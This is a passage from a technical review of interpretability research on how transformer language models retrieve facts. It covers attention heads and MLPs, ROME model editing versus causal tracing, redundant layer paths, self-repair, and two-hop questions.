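| Rome | 3 (48.8%) | 0 (6.3%) | 3 (11.4%) |
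| Spain | 0 (2.4%) | 2 (46.8%) | 2 (4.2%) |

The subject part doesn't distinguish Italy from Rome, and the relation part doesn't distinguish Italy from Spain, but Italy clearly scores highest when the two are added. The gain is so large because softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit, so adding two logits multiplies the resulting exponentials. Averaging the two sets of probabilities instead would leave Italy at about 48 percent.

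If the question is about the city instead, the subject part stays the same, but the relation part might add 2 to Rome and Madrid and nothing to Italy. Rome then has the highest score, 5, and the same 84.4 percent probability, even though no component had to look up the Colosseum's city in particular.

Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models work this way because running several simple computations in parallel is easier than combining subject and relation step by step. Because of the softmax, a little support for wrong answers also does little harm as long as the correct one ends up well ahead. They compare the method to recognizing multiples of six by giving a number one point if it is divisible by two and another if it is divisible by three, then requiring a total above 1.5.

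The example also suggests why earlier work could miss the relation's contribution. Researchers often measure the difference between the logits of two candidates, such as Italy and Spain. The relation part adds 2 to both logits, so it cancels out of the difference, even though Rome would tie with Italy without it.

### How well the additive account holds up

If the model needs all four sources, removing any of them should hurt. Chughtai and colleagues removed each group's direct contribution to the output but left its effect on later components in place, so that those components wouldn't compensate for the loss. They then measured how much the model's loss increased (the loss is higher when the correct answer is less probable):

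| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| is a product by the company of | 112% | 578% | 146% | 249% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

All four sources matter for every relation, but how much each contributes varies widely from one relation to another. Subject heads contribute little for sports, where mixed heads do most of the reading from the subject, and relation heads contribute little for macronutrients.

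A more direct test of selection is whether a head's attention to the subject depends on the question. This is because the relation can change how strongly a head attends to the subject, but not what it copies from there. The layer-17 head that extracts countries and cities does attend more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city, which is the kind of query Geva and colleagues propose. But Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and consider the mechanism relatively unimportant in their data. Other subject heads either attended to the subject regardless of the question or varied in ways the researchers couldn't interpret.

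The data are limited because the researchers wrote the 106 prompts by hand and mainly used facts with common, clear-cut answers, such as sports and countries, which also produce the strongest signals in single heads. They found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, but checked only two relations in those models. They also acknowledge that the boundaries between the types are somewhat arbitrary. With a cutoff ratio of five instead of ten, some mixed heads would count as subject or relation heads.

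Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the output. If a head brings "France" to the last position and a later MLP uses it to produce "Paris", the measure misses the head's contribution through that MLP. It also identifies the position a head reads from, which may not be where the information originated.

### Subject information in the relation tokens

The last of these limits matters in the larger Pythia 6.9B. A head in layer 26 reads only from the relation tokens, but it extracts "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. It counts as a relation head under the ten-to-one rule, although its output depends on the subject.

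Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had already copied information about the athlete to the token "sport". When they blocked all attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the later head again raised the same set of sports for every athlete. The relation tokens had therefore carried the subject's attribute. This indirect route may also help explain why Geva and colleagues still found some extraction events with the subject blocked.

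In Pythia 2.8B the detour is less important. The team blocked the same kind of attention for six mixed heads and checked where the correct answer ranked among the tokens that each head raised from the relation. Over 18 combinations of head and prompt, the rank got worse by 167 places on average, but the median change was 2 places. Almost all of the average came from a single case, in which the answer was already near rank 22,600. Some individual effects were clear, and for one head "Italy" fell from first place to 78th. Larger models may use this route more, but the evidence for that is one head in one model.

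A different approach in newer models also shows that the subject tokens supply only part of what attention brings to the last position. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify which of five relations a sentence expresses, such as "child" in a sentence about Jackie Shroff and Tiger Shroff. They applied the probes just before the model wrote the second name. In three Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B, accuracy was about 90 percent when the probes used the full output of each attention head, but about 65 percent when they used only the part that each head took from the last token of the first name. Guessing would give 20 percent.

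The experiment supports the claim that heads combine information from several tokens, but it is weaker evidence on whether the relation changes what they take from the subject. Under pure addition, the part from the subject wouldn't depend on the relation at all, so the 65 percent figure seems to favor selection. However, the subject often reveals the relation, since only certain kinds of things have children or a military rank. The prompts also showed the model the whole sentence with blanks before it wrote the names, so the vector at the first name could already contain the relation.

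### MLPs at the last position

In the three-stage account, the MLPs act mainly in the early layers, at the subject, and attention extracts the attribute. The 30 percent share in Pythia suggests that the MLPs at the last position deserve closer study. Three other studies support this, though they differ on what these MLPs do.

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studies how Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B handle questions with several answers, such as a request for three cities in China. In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the logit of the subject ("China"), and the logits of the cities stayed close to zero. The MLPs from the middle layers onward then raised the logits of all three cities much more than attention did. In later layers, attention lowered the logits of cities the model had already listed, and the MLPs reinforced this.

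To check that the MLPs used the subject, Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last position to the subject tokens. The MLPs then raised the answers less. This conflicts with the Pythia result, where the MLPs raised the same answers whatever the subject. The type of fact may partly explain the conflict. Attention raised the answers more visibly for cities than for an artist's songs or an actor's movies, so the MLPs may contribute more when the possible answers are numerous and specific. Yan and Jia note that it is hard to tell whether an MLP recalls an answer from its own weights or amplifies one that is already in the residual stream. They also used only one wording for each model and type of question.

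#### Erasing, amplifying and turning a country into its capital

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They used 15 countries in 15 wordings of "The capital of X is". In layers 9 and 10, two attention heads bring the country's name to the last position. One of them, head 8 in layer 9, also maps some countries directly to their capitals.

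Lv and colleagues then approximated each MLP's output $m$ as a weighted sum of its inputs:

$$m \approx b + \sum_h c_h\,\mathrm{head}_h + c_0\,x$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, and $b$ is a constant vector for whatever the MLP adds beyond rescaling its inputs. A coefficient $c_h$ of −1 would mean the MLP erases the output of head $h$, and a positive coefficient means it amplifies that output. Replacing the real MLP outputs with this approximation barely changed the average logit of the correct capital, which was 13.15 in one case and 13.08 in the other.

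In layer 9, the head that brings in the country has the highest coefficient, but it is only 0.08. Ten of the twelve heads have negative coefficients, one as low as −0.64. The MLP therefore makes the country stand out mostly by canceling part of what other heads wrote, and only slightly by amplifying the country itself.

The MLP in layer 10 changes the word favored by the projection of the residual stream from the country, "France", to its capital, "Paris". Projecting the MLP's output alone shows neither word, because it is almost at right angles to both words' output vectors. The MLP shifts the balance between two candidates that are already in the stream. The constant $b$ shows this shift more clearly. Within the plane defined by the two words' output vectors, it points almost directly from the country toward the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 would be the same direction).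 For products and their developers, a relation closer to the one in "Beats Music is owned by", the similarity was 0.635.

Methods that examine each component separately, including direct logit attribution, can therefore miss a decisive one. But $b$ is the same for every country, so it can't distinguish Paris from Rome. It can only favor capitals over countries in general, which is close to what Chughtai and colleagues found for the MLPs in Pythia. The information about which capital is correct has to come from elsewhere, such as the head that maps countries to capitals.

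The last layer makes the correct answer less likely. Most of its heads attend to the first position and add common words such as "the" and "and", and its MLP moves the vector toward an average token. Lv and colleagues suggest that this protects the model from confident mistakes. By counteracting both effects in GPT-2 small, they raised the probability of the correct capital from 5.5 to 25.9 percent.

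#### How much of the relation's effect passes through late MLPs

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) measured the path of the relation in the same small model. Its method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, replaces one component's output at the last position with that component's output from another prompt, then compares the squared change in the answer's score with the normal variation between prompts. For the MLP in the first layer, the result was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation. It fell to 0.081 when they shared the relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared the subject. Attention in layer 9 showed the opposite pattern, and its result fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared the subject.

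This matches the order in the three-stage account, where the relation reaches the last position early and the subject arrives late. However, the first MLP at "by" receives only that token and whatever the first attention layer has brought there, so part of its sensitivity to the relation may just be a response to whether the prompt ends in "by" or "in".

Guo and colleagues then asked how the swap in the first MLP reaches the output. They kept the swap but reset the outputs of later components to their original values, and calculated the share of the damage that this undid:

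$$1 - \frac{\text{mean squared change with swap and reset}}{\text{mean squared change with swap alone}}$$

Resetting late attention and late MLPs together undid 0.82 of the damage. The MLPs alone accounted for 0.57, attention alone for 0.17, and resetting either one was enough to undo the remaining 0.08. These are shares of the damage from that one swap, and don't measure how much of factual recall overall takes place in the MLPs.

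These results bear on the choice between the two accounts. If the relation served mainly as a query, a wrong relation should do most of its damage by changing what the late attention heads extract, and resetting those heads' outputs should undo most of it. Late attention accounts for at most 0.25 of the damage, even with the overlap included. In GPT-2 small, the relation therefore seems to act more through late MLPs, which fits the additive account. It is still unknown whether this holds in larger models.

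### Where the two accounts are compatible

Much of the evidence for selection also fits addition. When Fierro and colleagues inserted the last-position vector from "The capital of France is" into a prompt about Germany, the model answered "Berlin". That vector may have worked as a query, or it may have contained support for capitals in general, to which the later layers added information from the "Germany" position. Both accounts require attention heads to read from the enriched subject vector. They differ on how precisely those heads pick the attribute and how much other components contribute to the answer.

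The linear formula for relations combines selection and addition, since its matrix $W$ selects from the subject vector and its constant $b$ works like a relation head. A strictly additive model would need only one $W$ for all relations.

The model most plausibly combines selection and addition. Heads that specialize in places or sports already narrow down what comes from the subject, and a few of them adjust their attention to the question. The model also adds general support for answers of the right type. In Pythia 2.8B, addition seems to contribute more than selection, at least for sports, countries and similar facts.

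Addition can't be enough for every question, though. Suppose a person was born in Paris and died in Rome. Both cities are attributes of the subject and the right type of answer to "was born in". Support that goes to every city would raise them equally, so the model needs a component that distinguishes a birthplace from a place of death. Chughtai and colleagues used ten relations, no two of which have the same type of answer for the same subject, so their prompts couldn't show how much selection such facts require.

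## How many layers and routes one fact requires

Several components contribute to each answer at the last position. Experiments also show that a model can often reach the same answer through different sets of layers, so the fact itself may not have a single location, such as one MLP layer that links Beats Music to Apple. Model editing, which changes a fact by changing a few of the model's weights, at first seemed to support a single location, but later experiments showed that edits also succeed far from the layers that causal tracing identifies.

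### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. To test this, they wrote new facts into a single layer with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the MLP's second matrix, $W$, as a table that returns a value for each key. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, it takes three steps:

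1. It runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the activations inside the MLP at the last subject token. The average is the key $k_*$.
2. It searches for an MLP output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes its continuation of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. It changes $W$ so that the matrix returns $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

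The matrix $C$, computed from Wikipedia text, describes the directions that other keys commonly use, and the formula limits the change in those directions. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix, a key at right angles to $k_*$ keeps its old value. A key of the same length as $k_*$ and with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to it has its value shifted by 30 percent of the change made to the value of $k_*$, so an edit can spread to similar subjects.

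In 7,500 tests of editing facts in GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and for 96.4 percent of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, it was more probable than the new one 75.4 percent of the time after editing, compared with 78.1 percent before. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

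Edits carried over to reworded prompts best when made at the last subject token, around layer 18. Meng and colleagues had found the early site in the same region by causal tracing, so they concluded that the model stores facts there.

### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

That conclusion comes from comparing averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact. If edits work best where the model stores a fact, a fact that tracing finds around layer 5 should be easier to edit in layer 5 than in layer 17, and the reverse should hold for a fact found around layer 17.

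They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows and edited each one separately in nine of the model's 28 layers. Many facts had their tracing peak outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for edits, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each edit, they calculated a rewrite score:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer, and a score of 1 means the edit raised $p$ as far as possible. In layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

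However, ROME's scores varied little between most layers, which left little for tracing to predict. They averaged above 96 percent in every tested layer except the last, so much of the 94.7 percent probably comes from that one poor layer. But other measures of success, including reworded prompts, gave the same result. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model answer correctly even with noise added to the subject. Even for this last goal, which is closest to causal tracing, tracing explained only about 3 percent more of the variance than the choice of layer alone.

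Tracing scores and editing success can still agree when averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between the two measures across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream also worked in many layers with low tracing scores.

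When editing facts, using one well-chosen layer for a whole dataset usually works almost as well as using the best layer for each fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared the two approaches by editing facts in every layer of three models. One exception was a set of biographical texts in GPT-2 XL, where accuracy was 89 percent with the best layer for each text, 83 percent with the best fixed layer, and 69 percent with the layer chosen by causal tracing. In Llama-2-7B, even randomly chosen layers averaged 95.8 percent on another dataset, compared with 96.3 percent for layers that Datta and colleagues chose with their own method.

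The layer that tracing identifies also depends on the prompt's wording and the model's training. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was phrased. *Moir* (2026) found that instruction tuning moved the average peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact. Wang and Veitch (2025) reached a similar conclusion about edits to internal vectors in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* In their example, the best possible edits at random locations changed the model's behavior as effectively as retraining the whole model.

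### Finding a minimal path

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for a small set of layers that is enough to process the subject, rather than for the layer that stores a fact. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, all with one-token answers that the model predicted correctly. Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

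The first step uses an operation called lock. The experimenters take the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer $\ell$ and copy them into all higher layers:

$$x_e^{\ell'} \leftarrow x_e^{\ell} \quad \text{for every } \ell' > \ell$$

Here $e$ stands for the subject's positions. Once locked, the subject's vectors stop changing, while the vectors at all other positions update as usual. If the lock is applied in a very early layer, the model might answer "The". The sufficient layer is the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" after the lock. In the paper's illustration, this is layer 9.

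Some of the layers before the sufficient one may be unnecessary. To find out, Hochman and colleagues also run the model on a counterfactual prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". An operation called isolate then tests a candidate path, such as layers 4 and 8:

1. Layer 4 receives Merkel's starting vectors directly, as if layers 0 to 3 did not exist.
2. Layer 8 receives the output of layer 4.
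3. The skipped layers receive the corresponding vectors for Gates.

The vectors for Gates are needed in the skipped layers because later tokens such as "is" can attend to the subject in every layer. If those layers still contained Merkel's vectors, information about her could reach the answer through them. With the vectors for Gates, any information from those layers supports "English" instead.

A greedy search builds the path by repeatedly taking the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the illustration, jumping from the starting vectors to layer 5 produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German". From layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. The search ends when locking the latest output gives the right answer or when it reaches the sufficient layer.

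To find an alternative path, the experimenters repeat the search without requiring it to end by the sufficient layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average sufficient layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average path length, including the starting vectors | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
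| Average length of alternative paths | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average final layer of alternative paths | 13.93 | 18.06 |

A typical path therefore uses about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, which is strong evidence that extracting a fact takes more than one layer. The evidence that paths skip layers is weaker in Llama, where two-thirds of paths use every layer up to the one where they end.

The alternative paths are longer and end later, partly because the search always takes the longest jump it can. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of the original path to the end of the alternative one also makes a working path. The search doesn't try every combination, so there may be many more.

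### What the final vectors leave out

Further tests show that the model needs the vectors at the end of the path. When the experimenters replaced these and all later subject vectors with the vectors for Gates, the model stopped giving the correct answer in more than 99 percent of cases.

However, these vectors alone are often not enough. When the experimenters kept these vectors in the higher layers but used the vectors for Gates in all earlier layers, the answer was wrong in 44.5 percent of cases in Llama and 56 percent in Qwen. Copying the final vectors into every layer still failed in 37 percent of cases in Llama and 63 percent in Qwen. The early layers probably need the subject in the format it normally has at that depth.

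Later tokens also collect information about the subject. In half of Llama's original paths and 64 percent of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass correct information about the subject to later positions. In about 15 percent of all paths, this was necessary as early as layer 0, where the subject's vectors contain little more than the pieces of the name. The lock doesn't remove information that later tokens have already collected, so the subject's positions have made their necessary contribution by the sufficient layer but don't necessarily contain everything the answer needs.

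Hochman and colleagues also used Patchscopes to test whether the model could spell out the subject's full name from the vectors along the path. It succeeded in at least one layer for only 12.9 percent of the original paths in Llama and 9.1 percent in Qwen. They conclude that a model can recall a fact without first forming a detectable representation of who the subject is.

This doesn't show that the model retrieves Merkel's language without identifying her. Kaplan and colleagues could read most multi-token words from layers 5 to 7 of Llama-2-7B, and many of Llama 3.1's paths end before those layers. The name may become readable only later, or the vectors may identify the subject in a format that the Patchscopes prompt can't decode.

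### Why attributes seem complete so early

The average sufficient layer in Llama is about a seventh of the way through the network. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, however, vocabulary projection shows the number of attributes at the last subject position rising far into the upper layers. These results come from different models and prompts, and the two methods also measure different things.

The lock concerns one attribute, while the attributes rate counts everything associated with the subject. Merkel's language could be available by layer 5, and her party and her training in chemistry only later. The lock also requires only that the right answer stay the most probable. If later layers normally raise its probability from 30 to 80 percent, the lock would not reflect that increase.

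As the athlete study suggested, vocabulary projection may also miss an attribute that attention heads can already extract. A vector could therefore hold enough information for the model to answer "German" even though its projection shows no related tokens.

The subject's vectors may not contain the attribute at the sufficient layer. The model still processes all other positions through the remaining layers, and the heads and MLPs at those positions could turn "German politician" into "German". In most of the prompts, the relation comes before the subject, so the model can already use "mother tongue" when it processes "Merkel", and the subject's vectors may carry information chosen for this question.

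Prompts that the model completes by guessing from a name could also lower the average. Hochman and colleagues did find prompts where the sufficient layer was as late as 15 or 20.

Most plausibly, the subject's vectors can support a particular answer well before vocabulary projection shows it, and later layers continue to add attributes and change their format. Running both methods on the same prompts in the same model would measure the gap.

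### Layers that undo or replace one another

The upper layers can also undo part of what earlier layers added. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution. The average cosine similarity between the two contributions was about −0.2. If both are equally large, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first added.

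The effect appears during pretraining and is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. An attribute that appears in one layer's projection may therefore be temporary. The effect could help explain why some layers can be skipped, if they partly correct the output of adjacent layers, but nobody has tested this on factual queries. The effect is absent in GPT-2, so projections from that model may be a poor guide to newer ones.

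Corrections of this kind happen in normal runs. Self-repair is a response to damage, and *The Hydra Effect* measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family with 32 layers, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. The experimenters compared two measures of each layer's importance at the last position:

- The direct effect is the layer's direct logit attribution for the predicted token.
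- The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt, so that later layers can respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should usually be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Suppose an attention layer directly adds 2 to the logit of "Apple" (invented numbers). When the experimenters replace its output, later layers together contribute 1.4 more than before, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The later layers make up for 70 percent of the loss, which is roughly the repair the experimenters found in the middle layers.

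The compensation comes from a later attention layer, which increases its support for the answer, and from late MLPs that normally reduce the logit of the top token but now reduce it less. Farther up the network, more of the compensation comes from the MLPs. At layer 23, a linear fit on the attention layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation.

This model learned self-repair without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Some researchers had suspected that models learn self-repair from dropout. One speculation is that training itself occasionally breaks components, which favors models that still work when this happens.

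Self-repair differs from the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found. It occurs at the last position, where the model extracts the answer, and later layers respond without further intervention. The alternative paths are different ways of processing the subject, and the experimenters had to force the subject's vectors through them.

### Whether redundancy explains the editing puzzle

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that only some happen to do so. If so, an edit to one layer could override a fact stored in another. However, they note that swapping a transformer's layers usually does serious damage, so it should matter at which layer information enters.

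Hochman and colleagues explain the puzzle differently. If retrieving a fact takes several steps, editing a layer that performs any necessary step can succeed, whether or not that layer stores the fact. In the Merkel example, changing the output of layer 4 could change what layer 8 retrieves.

This is plausible for early layers, but it doesn't explain why ROME also worked in the later layers 17, 21 and 25 of GPT-J. If GPT-J finishes processing the subject about as early as Llama and Qwen do, these layers come long after the last necessary step. Whether a layer is necessary also depends on the path, because one path can require a layer that another path to the same answer doesn't use.

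Overriding explains the late edits better. ROME searches for a vector that produces the new answer, so it only needs a route from the edited layer to the output. A case study by Benz and colleagues is consistent with this. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", the first related token enters the top ten of the vocabulary projection in layer 39. After an edit in layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24. This is only one example, but the model seems to process the new fact differently from the original.

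Both explanations could be partly right, but Hochman and colleagues did no editing experiments. A direct test would edit each fact in layers on and off its path and compare the results.

They also caution that the model may never use the alternative paths in a normal run, and that these paths could be remnants of training. One of their checks gives some reason for this caution. When they filled the skipped layers with the latest vectors from the path instead of those for Gates, path lengths stayed about the same, but the alternative paths ended later, at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9 in Llama and at 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen. The number of layers a fact requires therefore seems fairly stable. The alternative paths show that later layers can extract a fact, but the location of these paths depends on the experiment.

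### Distributed paths and single neurons

Activating a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, called an entity cell, was often enough for the model to answer questions about a missing entity. Many layers could still take part in retrieving the attributes, because Yona and colleagues describe these cells as a kind of vocabulary of entities that gives access to distributed factual circuits.

The model may also be able to identify an entity without its cell. The path search could test this by checking whether the model can still answer when the subject's vectors bypass the cell's layer.

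Hochman and colleagues didn't study Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the strongest evidence for entity cells, so the number of layers a fact requires in that model is still unknown.

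## Questions that need two facts in sequence

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", a model must first retrieve the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then the fact that he married Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop query and call Lennon, whom the prompt never names, the bridge entity. Models often complete a separate prompt for each fact correctly but still fail when one prompt requires both.

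The three-stage account suggests a reason. When a prompt names Lennon, the early layers can add Lennon's attributes to the vector at his name. When it names only "Imagine", the model first has to use those layers to identify the song and its performer. Each layer runs only once at each position, so if Lennon first appears in the vector at layer 9, the earlier layers can no longer add his attributes, and the second fact has to come from later layers. A single run through the network, or forward pass, therefore has fewer layers available for the second fact than for the first.

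### Where the two steps take place

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for both steps in six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". For each model, they then drew one group of queries that it answered correctly and another that it got wrong despite answering both single questions correctly. Each group had 172 to 656 queries.

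The experimenters used Patchscopes, which has the model decode its own saved vectors, at "Imagine" and at the last position. The table gives the share of queries for which they could read each entity in at least one layer, and the average layer where it first appeared:

| Model | Two-hop answer | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Final answer at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | Correct | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
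| | Wrong | 46%, layer 11.9 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80 layers) | Correct | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| | Wrong | 57%, layer 29.2 | 50%, layer 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | Correct | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| | Wrong | 78%, layer 4.9 | 65%, layer 13.6 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared before the final answer on average, as expected if the model looks up one fact after the other. It also appeared rather late. By comparison, Hochman and colleagues found that a named subject needs no further processing after about layer 5 in the similar Llama 3.1 8B, although they used a different method.

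Timing alone is weak evidence that lateness causes the failures, because the bridge entity appeared later in failed queries in four of the models but slightly earlier in the other two. It may matter more that in five of the six models, important information started moving from "Imagine" to the last position earlier in failed queries than in successful ones. In Llama 3 8B, this happened at layer 7.5 on average, more than four layers before the bridge entity became readable, so the last position may receive information about the song before the performer is available. The comparison is imperfect because, for failed queries, the knockout test counted any change in the output as a sign of important information.

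### Back-patching

If the second lookup fails because the early layers have already run, running them again should help. Back-patching does this in two steps:

1. The experimenters run the prompt and save the vector at one position after a later layer, such as layer 15.
2. They run the same prompt again, insert the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer, such as layer 5, and let the model continue.

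Layers 5 to 15 now process the vector a second time. If it already represents Lennon, they can enrich it with facts about him, much as if the prompt had named him.

Biran and colleagues patched the vector at "Imagine" and found that for 32 to 66 percent of the failed queries, depending on the model, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. Patching at the last position gave a range of 36 to 62 percent. These figures are upper bounds, because they chose the best pair after seeing which ones worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, and someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which pair will produce it.

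Some patches may also work for other reasons. In Llama 2 13B, patches at "Imagine" worked mostly when the saved vector came from a low layer. They probably gave the model a second chance to identify Lennon rather than Lennon's spouse. At the last position, the successful vectors came mostly from upper layers and worked best when inserted into low ones. These patches fit the explanation better, since the model then has a nearly finished first answer that the low layers can still process.

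### When the intermediate answer wins

In the "Imagine" prompt, both relations come before the subject, so the vector at "Imagine" can use them from the start. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied the opposite order in *Back Attention*, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". Since "spouse" comes later, the vectors up to "mother" are the same as in "Mozart's mother is". In the upper layers, the vector at "mother" therefore favors "Maria", the name of Mozart's mother, even though the correct answer is Leopold.

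Yu and colleagues first traced single facts in Llama-2-7B. Their method finds the neurons that most raise the answer's probability, then the earlier MLP neurons that activate them. They describe four stages. In a prompt about Mozart, the first two stages, enrichment and extraction at the subject, supply his general features, including both parents, mostly in layers 7 to 20. The last two repeat enrichment and extraction at the relation and the last position, where MLPs and attention combine these features with the relation, mostly in layers 20 to 31.

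For two-hop queries about people, researchers compared the correct answer with two likely mistakes. One is the bridge entity, which answers only the first step, and the other is the answer reached by skipping the first relation. In a query about Mozart, these were "Maria" and "Constanze", his own wife. Across 568 cases, the correct answer ranked highest of the three 52.3 percent of the time, the bridge entity 42.4 percent, and the answer that skips the first relation 5.3 percent.

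When the bridge entity outscored the final answer, the model drew more heavily on the vector at "mother", mainly around layer 28. This left only layers 28 to 31 to use Maria to find her husband. They raised the score of "Leopold", but they raised the score of "Maria" more. This partly supports the explanation in *Hopping Too Late*. The upper layers seem to contain some of the second fact, but too little to outweigh an intermediate answer already in a form ready for output.

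#### Letting lower layers read from higher ones

Yu and colleagues then added a component, back attention, that makes late results available to early layers. The model first runs normally. A lower layer then attends to vectors from higher layers:

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{h_s W_Q\,(h_t W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W_V W_O$$

Here $h_s$ contains the vectors that enter the lower layer, $h_t$ contains vectors from that layer and the layers above it, and $d'$ is the internal size of the component. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are new and need training. The model adds $B$ to the input of the lower layer and runs again from there. Unlike back-patching, this lets the last position use a vector from a late layer at another position, such as "mother", and the model learns which vectors to use.

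Yu and colleagues trained back attention at layer 6 while keeping the original weights fixed. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 8.8 to 42.7 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.5 to 37 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. For the prompt "Mozart's mother's spouse is", back attention copied information mainly from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last position.

The gain may partly come from training on the task, because the comparison is with the original models. An arithmetic experiment gives better evidence that the location matters. When Yu and colleagues applied back attention to one layer at a time in Llama-7B, accuracy on sums of three numbers peaked at 93.2 percent with layer 6, up from 67.1 percent, and fell steadily with higher layers.

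### What upper layers learn from single facts

The upper layers may be poor at looking up facts because training on single facts gives them little practice. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 8-layer models on 40,000 invented facts. For every fact, the training data included questions about that fact alone, but only 95 percent of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions.

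With long enough training, the models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already appeared in two-hop training questions. If it hadn't, accuracy stayed near chance. Whether the first fact had appeared in such questions mattered much less, and the models eventually learned to use first facts that hadn't.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the upper layers have to learn. For a single question, the lower layers already find the answer, so the upper layers only learn to turn it into an output token. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up a fact, and they learn to do this only for facts that training requires them to look up. Consistent with this, a linear function could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did for single questions, but not for two-hop ones.

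The researchers then had the model run the same four layers twice, so that the second lookup could use whatever the layers had learned for the first. Accuracy rose to 97 percent when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions, and to 84 percent when both facts were. On natural-language questions from Wikidata, accuracy in these two cases was 79 and 66 percent.

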